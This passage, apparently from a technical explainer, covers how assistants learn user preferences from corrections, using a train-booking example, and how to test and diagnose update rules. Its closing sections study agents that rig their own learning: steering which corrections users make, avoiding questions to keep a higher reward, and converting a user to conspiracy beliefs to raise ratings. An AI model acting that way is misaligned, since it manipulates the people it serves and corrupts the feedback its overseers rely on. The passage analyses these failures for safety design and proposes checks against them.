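| Design | Favourite tool identified | Accuracy on new requests | Rank correlation |
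|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the five latest successes | 62.5% | 27.2% | 0.28 |
| Language model with the full record of successes | 70.9% | 53.4% | 0.27 |
| Language model with the bandit's probabilities | 82.7% | 34.1% | 0.37 |
| Bandit alone | 99.9% | 80.4% | 0.54 |
| Success rates, with overrides | 92.5% | 82.5% | 0.29 |
| Bandit, with overrides | 100.0% | 84.3% | 0.54 |

Even with the bandit's probabilities in its prompt, the language model was right only 34.1% of the time, although those probabilities pointed to the right favourite in 82.7% of cases. The bandit alone did far better but couldn't follow a request for a specific tool. The other two language models showed the same overall pattern.

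The paper also proves that the combined system eventually gets closer to the user's preferences than the language model alone. But the proof assumes a learner that spreads its choices as the user does, while the tested learner always picks its top-scoring tool. The experiments are better evidence, although feedback in the main test was immediate and always correct, and choosing a favourite tool is simpler than weighing price against speed.

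The flight-booking task tests such a trade-off, and the explicit program again did much better than an untrained language model. Training Gemma to imitate the program's recommendations, including the uncertain early ones, closed most of the gap. But a reviewer would still have no reliable estimate to inspect, given what Tsvilodub and colleagues found when they probed the trained models.

### Which hybrids the evidence favours

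For repeated choices among options with known features, an agent should by default choose using numerical weights on those features. A language model is more useful for interpreting what the user says. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a flight-booking agent that treats each request as evidence about the weights, updates a probability distribution over them, and can then choose among new flights without further instructions. A train assistant could similarly treat "I'd pay extra not to change at night" as evidence about the weight on "direct". A language model can also supply the starting weights, within the limits reported in *Agentic-Priors*.

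Written preferences are the practical choice for writing and coding, because nobody has a short list of features for those tasks. The best-supported designs give each preference a scope and check whether the output complies. If users choose between complete replies, keeping several weighted hypotheses also looks promising, though the evidence comes from one study with 100 users. The tests of CIPHER, TellOnce and CLIPR show that some ways of writing preferences are better than others. They don't show that words are better than numbers, because none of them included an agent with numerical weights.

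A train assistant could keep weights for fare, speed and directness, along with a written condition for when to use the work-trip weights. A request such as "the fastest train today, please" would override the ranking from those weights once. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, the learner updates its estimate after every choice, including overrides, so a one-off request counts as evidence of a habit. The train assistant should instead leave its weights unchanged when the user limits a request to today.

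## Testing an update rule and finding out why it fails

An assistant can recommend good trains even when its update rule does nothing useful, if its starting estimate happens to suit the user. A designer can test the rule itself on simulated users, then on a log of past corrections, and finally with people. Simulation takes few resources and lets the designer calculate regret exactly. Only tests with people can show whether users would bother to make the corrections.

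### Simulated users with known weights

A simulated user is a program with a preference vector, w*, that the designer chose. The designer creates a few hundred of them, gives each a series of train lists and applies the update rule to their corrections. As a baseline, the designer should also run the same lists through a version of the assistant that never updates its estimate.

| What to vary | Example settings | What it tests |
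|---|---|---|
| Rate | Corrects 100%, 30% or 10% of poor recommendations | How long the assistant depends on its starting estimate |
| Error | Reverses 0%, 10% or 25% of corrections by accident | Whether slips cancel out |
| Bias | Takes the top train unread on 0%, 30% or 60% of trips | Whether the assistant becomes sure of something false |

A test can give misleadingly good results if the simulated user chooses according to the likelihood that the rule assumes. If the designer also draws the users' weights from the rule's prior, an exact Bayesian rule's 90% intervals will contain the true weights 90% of the time by construction. Such a test can reveal a programming error or a poor approximation, but not a wrong assumption about people.

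Suppose a user's true weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which makes A slightly better for them than B, and the assistant lists B first on every trip. The assistant treats each booking as a choice between A and B with β = 5, and compares the true weights with a wrong set, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). If the user follows the formula, twenty bookings typically favour the true weights by about half a million to one. If the user instead books the first train listed without reading the rest on 60% of trips, twenty bookings typically favour the wrong weights by 30 to 1.

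Losey and colleagues compared a full belief with a point estimate using a simulated person who did not follow the robot's model of human behaviour. This person guided the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far. They got very similar results when they repeated the test with a person who did follow the model. A rule's advantage is more credible if it appears in both tests.

### Language models as simulated users

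Many researchers have a language model play the user, especially when corrections come as sentences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their details at once and tended to change their approach without saying so when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

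A simulator that doesn't object to mistakes provides too little feedback for a correction rule to learn from. But the best simulator scored 88.1 on reactions to errors alone, close to the human score of 93.5. This score compares how often people and simulators react in certain ways, not whether they react to the same mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues, who developed TellOnce to turn corrections into written rules, did check the timing. They took 790 moments from the histories of five AI researchers, including 357 where the researcher had corrected the agent and 433 where they had not. The results are averages over the five researchers.

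| Question about the simulated user | Result |
|---|---|
| When it made a correction, had the researcher made one too? (precision) | 0.864 |
| When the researcher made a correction, did it make one too? (recall) | 0.953 |
| When the researcher made no correction, did it stay silent? | 0.940 |
| When the researcher made a correction, did its feedback recover the underlying preference? | 0.668 |

The simulator was much better at predicting when a researcher would object than why. In a third of the cases where a researcher had made a correction, its feedback missed the preference behind it. An update rule that learned from this feedback would often change the wrong weight. The simulator's precision also depends on how common corrections are. They made up 45% of the test, but if a real user corrected only 5% of outputs, fewer than half of the simulator's objections would match a real correction,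 assuming the same recall and false alarm rate.

An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the user, and it varied by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

*PRISM-X* (2026) describes a way to find where a simulator goes wrong. In one condition, the simulated user ranks conversations that a real person had with four models. In the other, it holds its own conversations and ranks those. The designer of the train assistant could show a simulator the lists that real users saw and compare its reranks with theirs before letting it use the assistant freely.

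### Replaying logged corrections

A log of real corrections shows whether the rule can predict what people do next. The designer starts with the estimate a new user would have and goes through each person's log in order:

1. Take the next list and calculate the probability of what the user did with it.
2. Record a score for that prediction.
3. Update the estimate and move on.

A common score is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the observed correction, measured here in bits. With β = 5, the original estimate gives a 44% probability that B is moved above A, so that move scores 1.19 bits. If the same move appears again in the log, it scores 0.75 bits after an additive update with η = 0.1 and 0.93 bits after a logistic one. Guessing 50% would score 1 bit each time.

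The log must include lists that users opened but didn't correct. If it contains only corrections, a useless rule that always predicts disagreement with the agent will be right every time. Even a complete log only records responses to what the old agent showed. You can't learn from replay what users would have done with the new rule's recommendations, so it measures prediction accuracy rather than regret.

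The designer should also test the rule on tasks the agent has not learned from, with further updates turned off. TellOnce did this by assigning whole tasks to either learning or testing. An agent that passes this test has kept what it learned and isn't relying on reminders.

### A study with people

Nobody knows a real person's w*, so Losey and colleagues gave their participants an objective. They showed each person the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to correct the robot with as little interaction as possible. They could then measure how far the robot's path was from the desired one.

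In their first study, ten people used a robot arm that learned from pushes and another that gave way to each push and then returned to its original plan. Each person tried both, in an order the researchers varied so that practice wouldn't favour either one. With the learning robot, people spent significantly less time and force on corrections, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one. They also felt it understood them better, but they didn't find it more predictable.

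Borrowed objectives, like the practice goals for estimating β, leave out people's uncertainty about their own tastes. A longer trial in which people book their own trips would include that uncertainty. The designer would randomly assign each participant one of the rules, and could occasionally ask them to choose between the assistant's recommendation and another train.

### What each measure misses

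| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Utility lost through the agent's choices | Wrong weights that haven't affected a choice yet |
| Angle between ŵ and w* | How close the ratios between weights are | Whether the remaining error changes any choice |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Side effects and noise | How large each update was |
| Corrections per task | How often the user intervenes | Poor recommendations that the user left alone |

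The original estimate is at an angle of 46° to w* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). One additive update with η = 0.1 reduces the angle to 37° and the regret on the list of three trains to zero. The estimate (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) is closer to w*, at 21°, but it ranks C first, which gives a regret of 0.03. Losey and colleagues used the product ŵ·w* instead of the angle, but the product also depends on the size of the weights.

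The same additive update raises the weight on "quick" from 0.30 to 0.33, away from its true value of 0.20. A count of wrong-direction updates would include this change, even though the estimate as a whole improved. The count can also fall without saving the user any work, as happened in the study of the one-feature rule.

Corrections per task is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because it can fall without the recommendations improving. It equals the share of recommendations that are poor multiplied by the chance that the user corrects a poor one. If 40% of recommendations are poor and the user corrects three quarters of them, there are 0.30 corrections per task. A drop to 0.10 could mean that the user still corrects three quarters of poor recommendations and only about 13% are now poor, or that 40% are still poor and the user now corrects only a quarter of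 them.

A rule that learns nothing can look better than one that works if they are compared by number of corrections. Suppose a user makes ten trips with each of two assistants. The user corrects the good assistant three times, after which it always shows B. The user corrects the bad assistant only twice, sees no change, and takes A on the other eight trips, losing 3.52 in total.

Simulation won't reveal this problem unless the designer allows for it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the usual simulated user can't decline the goal, because its willingness is a fixed input. A better simulated user would become less likely to make a correction each time the assistant ignored one. With real users, the designer should also count abandoned bookings and trains booked elsewhere, and ask users about a small random sample of the recommendations that nobody corrected.

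### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Probable causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights swing back and forth | Steps too large for the noise, or two contexts or two people sharing one estimate | Replay the log with half the step size, then with separate estimates for each context or person |
| The estimate stops moving | Shrinking steps, a variance that is too small, a multiplicative weight stuck at zero, or a feature that never varies | Feed in an artificial correction and see which weights move |
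| One correction changes unrelated choices | An oversized step, mismatched feature scales, or side effects on features the user didn't mean to change | Rank a set of stored lists before and after the update |
| The same correction keeps recurring | A missing feature, steps too small, or an agent that doesn't use its estimate | Calculate ŵ·Δ after the update |
| Confidence rises while errors persist | β too high, a consistent bias, or related corrections counted as independent | Compare predicted probabilities with what users did |

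When a correction recurs, the sign of ŵ·Δ narrows down the cause. If it is positive and the agent still prefers the old option, the agent is not choosing by its estimate. This is common when the estimate consists of sentences. In the TellOnce diagnostic test, agents that stored past corrections in the Mem0 memory system still violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences. Some repeated the rule in their plan but didn't follow it. If ŵ·Δ is negative, the update step was too small or other corrections have cancelled its effect. If no permitted weights could make ŵ·Δ positive, as with the quiet carriage on train D, the problem is the feature map.

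Checking whether the assistant's confidence is well calibrated takes more data than one user provides. Suppose the assistant gives 90% probability to each of ten predictions and gets seven right. A well-calibrated assistant would get seven or fewer right 7% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a fault. With 70 right out of 100, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the designer should replay the log with a smaller β. If the errors are all in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be a bias or a missing feature, and changing β won't remove it.

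### Showing, undoing and limiting updates

An explicit estimate lets users find some of these faults themselves, because the assistant can tell them what an update changed and what follows from it. Raw weights are a poor way to do this because only their ratios matter. After the additive update, the assistant could more clearly say that it now assumes the user would pay up to 36% of the fare range to avoid a change, up from 17%. It could add that B and C now both rank above A, so that a user who only cared about B can object.

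With the unscaled additive rule, the assistant can undo an update by subtracting ηΔ. Subtracting the update can fail with other rules. Suppose the user moves B above A by accident, and the passive-aggressive rule changes the estimate to (0.552, 0.336, 0.220). The user later books B instead of A on purpose, but the rule makes no change because B already leads by the required margin. If the assistant then subtracts the accidental update, A returns to the top and the deliberate choice has no effect. Replaying the log without the accidental correction avoids this problem, so the assistant should store the starting estimate and every list and correction.

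The assistant should also avoid changing its estimate in the middle of a task. TellOnce prevents this by keeping the same version of its rules until the user's next message.

Some weights need a limit on how much each correction can change them, because a mistake could leave the user stranded. Suppose a wheelchair user's assistant has a weight of 0.4 on step-free stations. The user books four trips for a friend, each time replacing a step-free route with a cheaper one that has steps. With η = 0.1, the additive rule reduces the weight to zero. A limit of 0.02 per correction would leave it at 0.32. The limit also slows learning when the user's preferences really change, so when several corrections reach it, the assistant should ask the user whether their preference has changed. If the user can never manage without step-free access, it should be a fixed requirement that no correction can trade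 against price.

### When an agent gains by steering the corrections

A more serious failure can occur if the agent plans ahead and its reward depends on its own later estimate. Train B is worth 0.77 to the user with weights w*, but it would score 1.0 if the assistant believed that only directness mattered. An agent that expects many direct trains would get more reward by acquiring that belief. It could do so without deceiving anyone, by continuing to list A first, knowing that the user will move B up and that each move raises the weight on "direct".

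Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change what it expects to learn on average. The additive rule is riggable. Suppose the agent considers ŵ and w* equally likely, and the user always ranks A and B using the choice formula with β = 5. If the agent lists A first, the user has a 67% chance of moving B up, so with η = 0.1 the weight on "direct" rises by 0.067 on average. If it lists B first, the user has a 33% chance of moving A up, and the weight falls by 0.033 on average.

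Bayes' rule doesn't have this problem if its likelihood is right and the agent also updates when the user leaves the order alone. The probability of w* rises from 50% to 67% if the user prefers B and falls to 15% if the user prefers A. The average, weighted by how likely each preference is, is still 50%, whichever train the agent listed first. The agent can choose lists that it expects to learn more from, but it can't expect any list to raise or lower the probability of w* on average.

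Armstrong and colleagues also showed that an agent may avoid learning. In a small simulation, it could ask either parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It stayed undecided about which career was right, became a banker and calculated its reward as 4.9, although its true reward was -0.1. An assistant that made its lists hard to correct would be doing something similar.

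Their remedy is to learn what the person would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default behaviour. The agent then has no reason to influence the actual answer. But they warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and a correction loop is such a process.

### Separating the estimator from the actor

Armstrong's forum post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that choosing a prior solves little, because the difficulty lies in the assumption that links behaviour to preferences. An AI that assumes people know what they want and act on it fairly rationally could give someone heroin and treat their later requests for more as proof that they like it.

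A critic replied that this describes a system in which an estimator infers preferences by a fixed rule, and an actor, which understands the world better, maximises whatever the estimator reports at the end. The actor gains by misleading the estimator. The critic's alternative is an assistance game, in which one agent both infers preferences and acts, maximising the utility it expects under its original prior. The person's true preferences stay fixed throughout, so the agent can't gain by changing its own beliefs about them. It could still try heroin as an experiment and draw the wrong conclusion, but it wouldn't do so to make its task easier.

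Armstrong answered that the AI needn't see any conflict between the two parts. If it can predict the requests for more heroin, it will conclude from its own assumption that the person wants heroin. The critic is right that the assistance game removes the reward for rigging, but Armstrong's objection still applies to the likelihood, which can be wrong in either design. The critic also conceded that a policy built on fixed preferences may fail if people's preferences change during the interaction.

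*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies that case. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at -100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of his ratings over three or more steps will always convert him.

Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click may show clickbait, even though this later reduces users' trust. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The safest one permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In some examples, this left doing nothing as the only option. The examples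 are small and invented, but they show that none of the eight objectives is safe and useful in every case.

For agents that learn from corrections, the argument applies to some designs and not others:

| Design | Does the agent gain by steering corrections? |
|---|---|
| Ranks each list by its current ŵ, without planning ahead | No, although its lists can still skew a riggable update rule |
| Trained to get high ratings or few corrections over many trips | Yes |
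| Plans ahead and scores the plan by its own later estimate | Yes, most directly |
| Plans ahead using the estimate it had at the start | Not by changing the estimate, but it may ignore or prevent a change of mind |
| Maximises expected utility under its prior, as in an assistance game | No, if the user's preferences are fixed |

The train assistant is in the first row. Keeping the estimator separate from the actor is safe there because the assistant's objective contains only the score of the current list. The incentive returns if a developer tests several versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the fewest corrections per task. That selects for versions that discourage corrections, even if none of them plans ahead.

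A designer can check for steering by ordering a small share of lists at random, as in the remedy for position bias. If corrections to those lists move the weights in a different direction than corrections to the assistant's own lists do, what the assistant chooses to show is affecting what it learns.
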